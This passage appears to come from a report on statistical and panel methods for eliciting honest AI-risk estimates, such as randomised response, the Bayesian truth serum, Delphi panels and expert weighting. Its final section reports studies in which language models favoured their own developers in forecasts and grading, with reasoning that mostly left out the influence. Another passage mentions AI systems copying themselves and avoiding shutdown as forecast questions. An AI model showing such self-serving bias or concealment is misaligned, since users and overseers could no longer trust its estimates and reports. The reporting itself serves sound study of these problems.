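If p is 0.75 and 40% of 400 staff answer yes, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%. The standard error of the 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by 2p − 1 doubles it to 4.9 points. If the same 400 people had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 2.3 points. Randomised response would need about 1,830 people to be as precise.

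The protection is only partial. Someone who learned that a colleague had answered yes could calculate a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.3 / 0.4) that the colleague is worried, compared with 30% for staff in general. Lowering p to 0.6 would reduce the 56% to 39% but raise the standard error to 12.5 points.

The most encouraging test comes from Mississippi, where voters in 2011 rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro sampled people from 19 counties who had voted, according to official records. In those counties 65% of voters had voted against the amendment, but only 40% of the respondents who told interviewers directly how they had voted said they had voted against it.

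Before asking the direct question, interviewers had asked some of the sample to toss a coin and answer yes if it landed heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Only people who got tails and had voted against it would answer no. About half of the opponents would get tails, so the estimated share of opponents was twice the share who answered no. About 31.5% answered no, which gives an estimate of 63%, very close to the true share.

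It is unclear why this worked so well. Anyone who answered no revealed that they had opposed the amendment, so the design did not protect the people who were reluctant to admit it. Some respondents also misunderstood or ignored the instructions. In a practice question, about 8% gave an answer that implied they hadn't voted. Of those willing to say how their first coin had landed, 65% said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated that if the extra heads came from people who never tossed a coin, the estimate would fall to 55%, still closer to the truth than the direct answers.

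Höglinger and Jann's own test was less favourable. They gave some 6,000 online participants a chance to win $2 at dice. Half of them privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. Only one prediction in six should have come true, so Höglinger and Jann could work out that about 25% of these players had cheated. When asked directly, only 10% of the cheats admitted it. Two common forms of randomised response did no better than direct questioning, allowing for chance.

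In a variant called the crosswise model, respondents consider a sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same. The formula is the same as before, with p as the probability of a yes to the harmless question. This method got almost 30% of the cheats to admit cheating, but it also classified about 11% of the honest players as cheats. Höglinger and Jann found that none of the techniques outperformed direct questions.

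Careless answers could explain the false confessions. People who pick an answer at random say "the same" half the time, so the formula counts half of them as guilty. If 20% of respondents did this, the estimate would be 10% even if nobody were guilty. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* describes a survey in which the method estimated that 8% of respondents had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, though the true figures were close to zero. If few staff think their own lab is the most dangerous, false confessions from careless answers could easily outnumber real ones.

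Randomised response can also produce estimates that are too low, because it sometimes requires innocent people to give an answer that sounds guilty, and they may refuse. In the earlier example, 25% of staff should answer yes even if none of them is worried. If only 15% do, the formula estimates that −20% of staff are worried. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) report several experiments that produced negative estimates in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. They traced the problem to respondents' fear that others would misread an innocent answer, and it disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable. The method may therefore fail most often at labs where colleagues regard worry as disloyal.

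### Counting items on a list

In a list experiment, which needs no coin toss, the organisers give a random half of the staff four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at a university", and ask how many are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same statements plus "I think my lab is more dangerous than its main rivals". If the average counts are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference of 0.3 suggests that about 30% of staff agree with the added statement.

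The harmless statements make the result much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and 200 people see each list, the standard error is 10 percentage points. The organisers would need about 7,600 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 400. The method also reveals the sensitive answer of anyone who reports that all five statements are true. To make this less likely, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose items that rarely apply to the same person, such as paying union dues and donating to the conservative Tea Party movement.

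Their list experiment in Mississippi nevertheless performed poorly. A simple comparison of the two lists suggested that 44% had opposed the amendment, with a margin of error from 31% to 57%, hardly better than the 40% from direct questions. A more elaborate analysis by county gave an estimate about 15 to 18 points too low, compared with about 23 to 25 points for the direct question.

PoliSciData summarises a study of two other list experiments, on whether people had voted, where researchers could check the answers. Careless errors in the list experiments were so common that direct questions were more accurate overall, even though some people lied when asked directly.

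Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and precision. In the examples with 400 staff, randomised response would be more accurate than a direct question only if dishonesty shifted the direct result by more than about four points. For a list experiment, the threshold is about ten points. Both figures assume that everyone follows the instructions, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

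### What colleagues would say

Organisers can also ask respondents what most people at their lab believe. An engineer may find it easier to say "most people here think our safeguards are too weak" than to give that opinion as their own.

Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and says most colleagues would put it at 5%. If the engineer rarely hears colleagues discuss the subject, they have little but their own opinion to go on, and the 5% may be their real view. If people at the lab often talk about risk, the 5% may be an accurate report of what colleagues think. Or the engineer may think that colleagues are alarmist.

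When doctors say that drug promotion influences other doctors but not themselves, a low opinion of others is a likely explanation. In surveys of misconduct, a low opinion of colleagues raises the estimate. In surveys about AI risk, it can raise or lower the estimate, because respondents who think worry is sensible may consider their colleagues complacent, and those who think it foolish may consider them hysterical.

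The organisers could separate these explanations by comparing answers to several types of question. Suppose 20% of staff say directly that they put the risk above 5%, but staff guess that 50% of their colleagues put it that high. If randomised response also gives about 50%, many staff are probably hiding their views. If it gives 20%, staff are more likely to be misjudging one another.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

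The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty when nobody can check the answers. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict how everyone else will answer it. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* gives the score of a respondent who chooses option k as:

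score = log(x_k / y_k) + α × [x_1 log(q_1 / x_1) + … + x_m log(q_m / x_m)]

Here x_k is the share of respondents who chose option k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The respondent's own predictions for the m options are q_1 to q_m, and α sets how much those predictions count.

The first term, called the information score, is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

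Suppose a large lab asks its staff whether it is more dangerous than its rivals. Everyone starts out thinking that either 40% or 10% of staff privately believe it is, with equal probability. People who believe it take their own view as evidence for the higher figure, so by Bayes' rule they raise its probability to 80% and predict that 34% of staff will say yes. People who don't believe it lower that probability to 40% and predict 22%.

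If the true share is 40% and everyone is honest, the geometric mean of the predictions is 26% for yes and 73% for no. With natural logarithms and α = 1, the scores are:

| | Staff who say yes | Staff who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | 0.424 | −0.196 |
| Prediction score | −0.008 | −0.082 |
| Total | 0.416 | −0.277 |

Yes scores higher here only because it is more common than people expected. If the true share were 10%, the information score would be −0.83 for yes and 0.16 for no. Respondents don't know the true share when they answer. Someone who believes the lab is more dangerous has an expected information score of 0.17 for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. For someone who doesn't believe it, the expected scores are −0.33 for yes and 0.02 for no. Both have the higher expected score if they tell the truth, provided that others do too.

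The incentive depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others'. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to training language models, notes that the incentive shrinks towards zero if everybody already knows how common each answer is. The incentive also shrinks if people give the same answer for different reasons. At an AI lab, one person might say yes because they fear spies will steal a model, and another because they expect a model to escape. Each person's answer would then be weaker evidence of what their colleagues think.

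The calculation also assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about their colleagues, which seems unlikely at a lab where optimists and pessimists mix with different people. With α = 1 the scores always add up to zero, so staff who all collude to give a reassuring answer earn as much on average as staff who all tell the truth. Because the method needs a fixed set of answers, a survey about risk would have to offer bands, such as 1% to 5%, instead of asking for an exact probability.

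### The serum among psychologists

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published a large test of the serum. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 replied. The anonymous questionnaire asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices.

Paying respondents by score would normally require organisers to know who gave which answers. The researchers avoided this by promising to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the serum. They didn't explain the formula but linked to the article that did. They told the control group only that they would make a donation.

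| Practice | Admitted by control group | Admitted by serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
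| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The difference was statistically clear for only two of the ten practices, stopping data collection early and presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. The serum tended to have the largest effect on the practices respondents considered hardest to defend, as expected if it leads people to admit what they would otherwise hide. But nobody knew what the respondents had done, and some may have admitted more because they assumed confessions would earn a bigger donation.

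The researchers also asked what percentage of other psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what percentage of those would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the second answer gives another estimate of how common the practice is. If 20% admit to something and people think 40% of offenders would admit it, the estimate is 50%. For falsifying data, the geometric mean of the serum group's admission rate and the two estimates based on colleagues was 9%. Only 1.7% of that group admitted it, so the other two estimates must have averaged about 20%. Either many psychologists were hiding fraud, or they judged their colleagues too harshly.

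Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, doubt that people can make such estimates. They asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what share of all hypothesis tests involved each questionable research practice. Most researchers run many tests, so this share should be much lower than the share of researchers who have ever used the practice. But the students' answers nearly matched the 2012 admission rates, so they were probably judging how plausible each practice sounded.

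Fiedler and Schwarz also criticised the wording of the 2012 questions. A careful researcher who runs many extra checks can't publish every measure, and journals seldom print failed studies, so an honest person might have to answer yes to the questions about leaving out measures and leaving out studies. People may also feel uncomfortable answering no ten times in a row.

Their main complaint was that readers took the share of people who had ever used a practice as a measure of how often it is used. They surveyed 1,138 German psychologists, using clearer wording for seven of the ten items, and asked those who admitted a practice how often they had used it. About 47% said they had claimed at least once to have predicted an unexpected result, but this happened in only about 10% of findings. Across all ten practices, admission rates were about five times higher than the estimated frequency.

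*Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* replies that the German admission rates were only slightly lower than the American ones and basically confirmed them, whereas Fiedler and Schwarz call the German rates clearly lower. The German rate was higher for unexpected findings, at least. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the admissions mean rather than whether the serum made people more honest.

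AI surveys can easily repeat the mistake. For example, the Movchan Agency's figure for AI workers who had kept quiet about a concern doesn't distinguish those who did so once from those who do so every week, and paying respondents for truthful answers would not make the question clearer.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that may never have a known answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

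Karger and colleagues tested this on questions that would soon have answers, so they could compare it with ordinary payment for accuracy. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They offered one group $100 prizes for accuracy and another the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, prizes depended on luck.

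On the scale used here, the control group's average error is zero and lower scores mean greater accuracy. The median score was −0.53 for participants paid for accuracy, −0.52 for those paid for matching the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) and −0.34 for the control group. On a stricter measure that also included how well people expressed their uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than payment for accuracy but better than the control.

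In another study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues report that the teams' recommendations converged and still looked sensible in hindsight. But each team earned money by agreeing with the other, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues for using the method on threats to human survival, and the 2022 tournament rewarded some predictions of other people's answers. The method is less certain to work for catastrophes than for oil prices a few weeks ahead, because forecasters may expect one another to be biased about catastrophes. In a simplified version of Karger and colleagues' model, someone who believes the risk is 10%, expects the other group to say 4%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize should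 answer 7%. They reply that people have little reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That is reasonable for elections and economic growth, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But large teams don't help with a lab's confidential test results, which no outsider can find.

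The method is therefore a poor way to measure an own-lab effect. If lab A's staff believe their lab's risk is 2% but expect outsiders to say 5%, a prize for matching outsiders encourages them to answer 5%. The gap would disappear from the data even though nobody had changed their mind. Organisers could instead divide A's staff into two groups and pay each for predicting the other's answers. The groups would have much of the same inside knowledge, but also the same bias.

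### Honest answers can still be too low

None of these methods corrects a belief that is sincere but biased. In the serum example, if staff sincerely believe that their lab is no more dangerous than its rivals, they do best by saying so, even if they are wrong. Reciprocal scoring may make people think harder, but they will still rely on biased beliefs if they expect the other group to share them. The experiments with advisers showed that even paying people directly for accuracy may leave a sincere bias in place.

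In the 2012 survey, psychologists who admitted to a questionable practice also rated whether it had been defensible, from 0 for no to 2 for yes, and their average answer was 1.7. They were honest about what they had done but may not have been impartial when they judged it defensible.

These methods could still help organisers estimate how much of the gap between lab staff and outside experts comes from dishonesty. Suppose 60% of outside experts put the risk at a lab above 5%, but only 20% of its staff do when asked directly. If randomised response raises the staff's figure to 30%, dishonesty accounts for about 10 points of the 40-point gap. The other 30 could come from biased beliefs, selection or inside knowledge. Even with 400 staff answering each version of the question, the ten-point rise would not quite be statistically significant, so only the largest labs could make this comparison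 on their own.

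## Expert panels and the weighting of their answers

Even honest experts can be biased, so organisers also try to reduce bias through how a panel works together and how they combine its answers. They can let panellists see one another's reasons, give more weight to those with good track records, or leave out those with a stake in the result.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts considered 24 risks from AI and, for each one they knew about, divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They could revise their ratings in October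 and November after seeing charts of the panel's answers and other people's comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. On average, the experts put the chance of such an outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. They also estimated how far "pragmatic", cost-effective precautions would help. The table shows five of the risks.

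| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 17% | 9% |

These figures are far higher than those from the 2022 tournament, but the tournament used a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity.

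Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limited the influence of such interests, and the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) repeats the argument. The argument holds for the influence of any one person, because between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and an answer 50 points too low would have moved an average by at most 1.5 points.

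The argument also holds for staff of the leading labs, but only because the panel had so few of them. Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of organisation, nine worked for a frontier AI company. If all nine had answered 10 points too low, the average across those 227 would have fallen by 0.4 points. If lab staff had made up half the panel, the same bias would have lowered the average by five points, even if the answers were anonymous.

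A bias that most panellists share is a bigger concern. The organisers looked for people who identify, assess or address harms from AI, and some panellists volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues accept that these volunteers may be more worried than other experts. Any bias the panel shares is therefore more likely to be pessimism than self-serving optimism.

Anonymity also has a drawback in a Delphi study, because panellists can't tell which comments come from people with a stake in the answer. For example, they can't tell whether a comment that existing safety tests are adequate came from an academic or from someone at the company that ran the tests.

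The published results don't compare experts by employer. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* organises the results by risk, by economic sector and by who is responsible, and the charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* let readers switch between levels of harm and add the effect of precautions. Saeri and colleagues have put their data online, but even if the files record each person's employer, a comparison would reveal little. The margin of error for dangerous capabilities suggests that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Only 120 panellists said they knew about that risk, so perhaps four of the nine frontier staff rated it. With so few, a gap of less than about 26 points between them and everyone else could be due to chance, and that threshold is larger than the panel's estimate itself, which was 22%. Adding staff of other companies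 would lower the threshold to about 14 points.

### Scattered and shared biases

Using several experts is good practice partly because it reduces individual biases, as Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) explain in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, but errors that everyone makes in the same direction do not cancel.

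Suppose each expert's error is the sum of a shared bias, b, and a personal error with standard deviation s, and that the personal errors are independent. The typical error of an average of n experts is then:

√(b² + s²/n)

If experts share a bias of three percentage points and their personal errors have a standard deviation of ten, one expert will typically miss by 10.4 points, the average of 25 experts by 3.6, and the average of 400 by 3.04. Adding more experts cannot bring the typical error below three points. A large panel's small margin of error can therefore make its answer look more reliable than it is.

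Opposite biases can cancel, but only if the panel has the right mix of people. If lab staff answer three points too low and safety researchers three points too high, a panel with equal numbers of each will be right on average, but one with three lab employees for every safety researcher will be 1.5 points too low. The organisers don't know the size of either bias, so they can't work out the right mix in advance.

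### Whether discussion helps

Discussion might correct a shared bias if somebody raises a fact or argument that the others had overlooked. The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method, gives experts a chance to do this without having to agree. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and the evidence, and makes a private estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and discuss the reasons for them.
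3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates, usually as a simple average.

For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Thinking about the extremes first discourages people from settling on a best guess and drawing a narrow range around it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this protocol to AI and adds superforecasters, who question the specialists about their reasoning during the discussion. This addition seems useful for surveys of lab staff, because outsiders are more likely to question assumptions that everyone in the industry shares.

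The evidence on whether discussion improves forecasts is mixed. In an Australian test of the IDEA protocol, 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were nearly always more accurate than individuals' forecasts, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. However, these participants had much less reason to prefer a particular answer than an AI company's staff would have.

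Discussion among like-minded people can strengthen the view they already share. In a Colorado experiment, small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder residents were more liberal, even in their private answers, and the Colorado Springs residents were more conservative. This doesn't show that discussion made anyone less accurate, because political opinions can't be scored for accuracy. But staff of a single lab who discussed its safety together could reassure one another in the same way.

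Discussion groups should mix employers, and no one should have to speak in front of their manager. The organisers should also publish the average of the private estimates made before discussion, because social pressure, rather than persuasion, may narrow any gap between staff and outsiders during discussion. They could measure the effect of discussion by randomly assigning staff to either mixed groups or groups from their own lab. If the own-lab effect shrank in the mixed groups and grew in the single-lab groups, the choice of group would strongly affect the results.

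AI risk panels have not yet produced good evidence on whether discussion makes experts more accurate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Nobody knows the right answers, so we can't tell which round of estimates was more accurate.

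### Worried and unworried people in one study

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute went further and ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who strongly disagreed about AI risk worked together. The 22 participants comprised a "concerned" camp, all specialists, and a camp of "sceptics", mainly superforecasters. They exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

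The concerned camp's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The medians started a factor of 250 apart and ended a factor of about 170 apart. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer to a question like this would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

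The camps were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low wellbeing or extinction in that time, and the concerned camp gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do great harm and how severe the harm would be.

The sceptics kept a very low estimate through weeks of argument, although most of them were generalist forecasters with no obvious stake in AI. So if lab staff kept a low estimate through a similar debate with outsiders, that alone would be weak evidence of self-interest.

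Looking for cruxes might work better for comparing labs than for predicting human extinction. Before an audit, a lab's staff and outside experts could agree on which findings would change their ratings of the lab, and by how much. Suppose the staff say they would raise their risk estimate from 2% to 6% if testers managed to steal a model in a security exercise. If the testers succeed and the staff find reasons to stay at 2%, that looks much more like motivated reasoning than their original estimate did.

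### Weighting experts by their record

Organisers can give more weight to experts who have been accurate instead of trying to change experts' minds. The American risk analyst Roger Cooke set out the best-known way to do this in 1991, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting among the methods now standard in high-stakes fields.

Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high value, which are meant to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the truth.

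The calibration score measures how well an expert's results match these percentages. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares of true answers in the four ranges, the mismatch is:

D = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert answering N seed questions would, by chance, have a value of 2ND at least as large as the one observed. With a reasonable number of questions, such an expert's 2ND roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means chance can hardly explain the mismatch.

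Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also uses an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a chosen minimum.

Suppose an auditor and two lab engineers answer 20 seed questions about the number of security incidents at various AI companies. The information scores in this example are assumed.

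| | Auditor | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the low value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Between low and middle | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Between middle and high | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of the total weight | 61% | 39% | 0.2% |

Engineer 2 gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the 20 true figures were above the engineer's high values, when only one should have been. The method gives this engineer's answers almost no weight, without anyone having to judge the engineer's motives. Engineer 1 works in the same industry but still gets a large weight, whereas excluding everyone who works for a lab would have removed both engineers.

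Many experts may score poorly because overconfidence is common. Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% confidence ranges contained the true value.

The calibration score doesn't depend on the direction of the errors, so organisers who want to detect optimism must check the direction separately. If six true answers fell below an engineer's low value and none above the high one, that engineer could get the same score as Engineer 2, despite being too pessimistic about incidents. Weighting also doesn't correct individual answers. If every panellist underestimates incidents, the method gives most weight to the least biased, and the combined estimate is still too low.

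Falconer and colleagues describe a method that does adjust experts' answers. A statistical model learns an expert's usual errors from past estimates and corrects the new ones. They point out that this is impossible without enough past questions with known answers. There are no such questions for AI catastrophe, and a correction learned from minor incidents may not work for estimates about a disaster.

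Performance weighting has a fairly good record in other fields. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, calculating weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted panels did better than simple averages in 26 studies. But the test questions came from the same sets as the questions that determined the weights, so the result doesn't show that the method works for much rarer events.

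### Seed questions about AI

Organisers of AI panels could base seed questions on security breaches, model withdrawals and missed safety deadlines, and take others from LEAP's monthly forecasts. They could also ask how many serious security flaws an outside tester will find in a new model, how often the model will break out of a test environment, or how many incidents companies will report to regulators in the next six months. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to settle, but they test knowledge of AI's abilities more than of its dangers.

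Staff may already know the answers to questions about their own lab, or be able to influence them. High scores on those questions would then show access to information rather than good judgement. The organisers should ask about several labs and score each person's answers about their own employer separately. If an engineer's ranges for incidents at rival labs are well calibrated, but the true figures for the engineer's own lab are repeatedly above the top of the range, that would suggest self-serving optimism.

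No one can yet test whether people who forecast near-term events well are also good at judging the chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament have known outcomes, including questions on AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on these near-term questions overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

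We therefore can't use accuracy scores to decide which group to trust on AI catastrophe by 2100, which AI specialists put at 12% and superforecasters at 2.13%. Weighting the groups equally would give an average of about 7%, which isn't close to either group's median. The groups could also be equally accurate overall but not on AI. The specialists had given an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong, but one question about mathematics is little evidence of which group is more accurate about catastrophe.

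If organisers split a disaster into steps, they may be able to weight experts' answers by accuracy scores for some of those steps. Murray and colleagues divide the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage done. Attempts and successes happen often enough to test forecasts of them. Organisers could weight answers by accuracy for those steps and use simple averages for the largest losses, which have no precedent. Splitting the risk would also show whether lab staff and outsiders disagree about how often attacks succeed or about how bad the worst ones would be.

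### Choosing the panel

The simplest way to keep one employer from dominating a panel is to average within each group before averaging across groups. Suppose a panel is estimating the risk from lab A. Its 60 members from lab A each put the risk at 2%, while its 20 members from lab B and 20 independent experts each put it at 6%. Averaging all 100 answers gives 3.6%, whereas giving the three groups equal weight gives 4.7%. Equal weighting limits the influence of a lab that sends many people, but it doesn't remove a bias that all labs share.

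Some public agencies go further and exclude people with a stake. The European Food Safety Authority's 2017 independence policy requires experts to declare their interests and generally bars them from a panel if they have worked in the previous two years for a company with an interest in the panel's subject. The agency can still invite such people as "hearing experts", who answer the panel's questions but take no part in its conclusions. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether chemicals and other exposures cause cancer, gives a similar role to "invited specialists", who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest.

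Excluding people with one kind of interest can give more influence to people with another. In 2017 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, saying this would make the committees more independent. Critics objected that the rule removed academics but not scientists working for industries the agency regulates. A federal court struck down the rule in 2020. An AI panel that excluded only company shareholders would likewise keep people whose grants or careers depend on the danger being real.

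The food safety model would suit AI panels fairly well. Lab staff could present test results and answer questions, and independent members would make the official estimate. The organisers could still ask the staff for estimates and publish them separately, to show readers how much the two groups differ. Saeri and colleagues could have done this for company staff as a whole, but the nine frontier employees among them were too few to report separately without risking their anonymity.

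Such a panel would still lose some inside knowledge. Li's study of grant committees found that members close to an applicant's field were biased but also better at recognising good work. Staff who give evidence can pass on facts, but some of what they know is hard to put into words. For example, someone may sense that a lab's managers ignore warnings without being able to prove it. Companies would also choose which staff to send and which results to show, so the panel should be able to request all the results of a given kind of test and to question former employees in private.

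Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the most useful results may be trade secrets or may help attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tiered disclosure, which would let panel members see evidence that the public can't. Access to that evidence would also make it safer to leave out the staff's estimates.

### Language models as panellists

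Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Murray and colleagues gave models the personas of different cybersecurity experts and compared their estimates with those of the nine human experts. The models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. Overall, they estimated a lower total risk with less uncertainty. This makes such a panel a poor safeguard against optimism, although the humans could have been too pessimistic. *Scalable Delphi* also cites a study in which models' ratings of future scenarios had a positive bias and agreed only moderately with people's.

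Models' forecasts may also be biased towards the companies that built them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts that said the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

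A model could have treated the bubble question as a request for advice on that company, which would make its name relevant. Betley and colleagues therefore also showed models a post that doubted whether language models would lead to human-level AI, tagged one company in it, and asked for the chance that any company would succeed this way. The tag should have made no difference, but two Claude models were more optimistic when it named Anthropic, and their reasoning mostly didn't mention the tag's influence.

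Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed the tests mainly on Claude models and so were more likely to find faults in those. GPT models sometimes showed bias too. Coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model but were labelled as the work of older Anthropic or OpenAI models. Anthropic's agent favoured answers attributed to an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's agent favoured those attributed to an OpenAI model in one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

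Experiments on older models suggest that this kind of favouritism can depend on which model the system takes itself to be. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" with pleasant and unpleasant words. The table shows how often its answers favoured GPT, where 50% would be neutral.

| How GPT-4o learned its identity | Answers that favoured GPT |
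|---|---|
| On the public ChatGPT website | 98% |
| Through the developers' interface, with no identity given | 53% |
| Told that it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| Told that it was Gemini | 0.2% |

Matching words is very different from estimating the risk of a catastrophe, and the models that Betley and colleagues tested may differ from GPT-4o. But organisers can easily copy the method. They could give a model the same description of a lab's safety practices many times, changing only the lab's name and the identity assigned to the model. Unlike people, who can't forget where they work, a model can start each estimate with no memory of the last.

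A model's estimate may change with the lab's name because of a reasonable prior belief rather than favouritism, since the model may have good grounds for thinking one lab more careful than another. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical made-up data about a military attack, described in some versions as China against Taiwan and in others as Turkey against Cyprus. The agents were more likely to predict success for the attack they already considered more plausible. To distinguish prior beliefs from favouritism, the organisers should compare models from different developers. If only Anthropic's models lower their estimates when Anthropic is named, general knowledge about the company is a poor explanation.

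Using several developers' models is also better than giving one model several personas. Ten personas of the same model are likely to share its biases, so averaging their answers would remove little more than random variation. Models from every major lab could rate every lab in a round-robin survey, which would need no employer's permission. However, this would measure the models' favouritism, which the labs' staff might not share.
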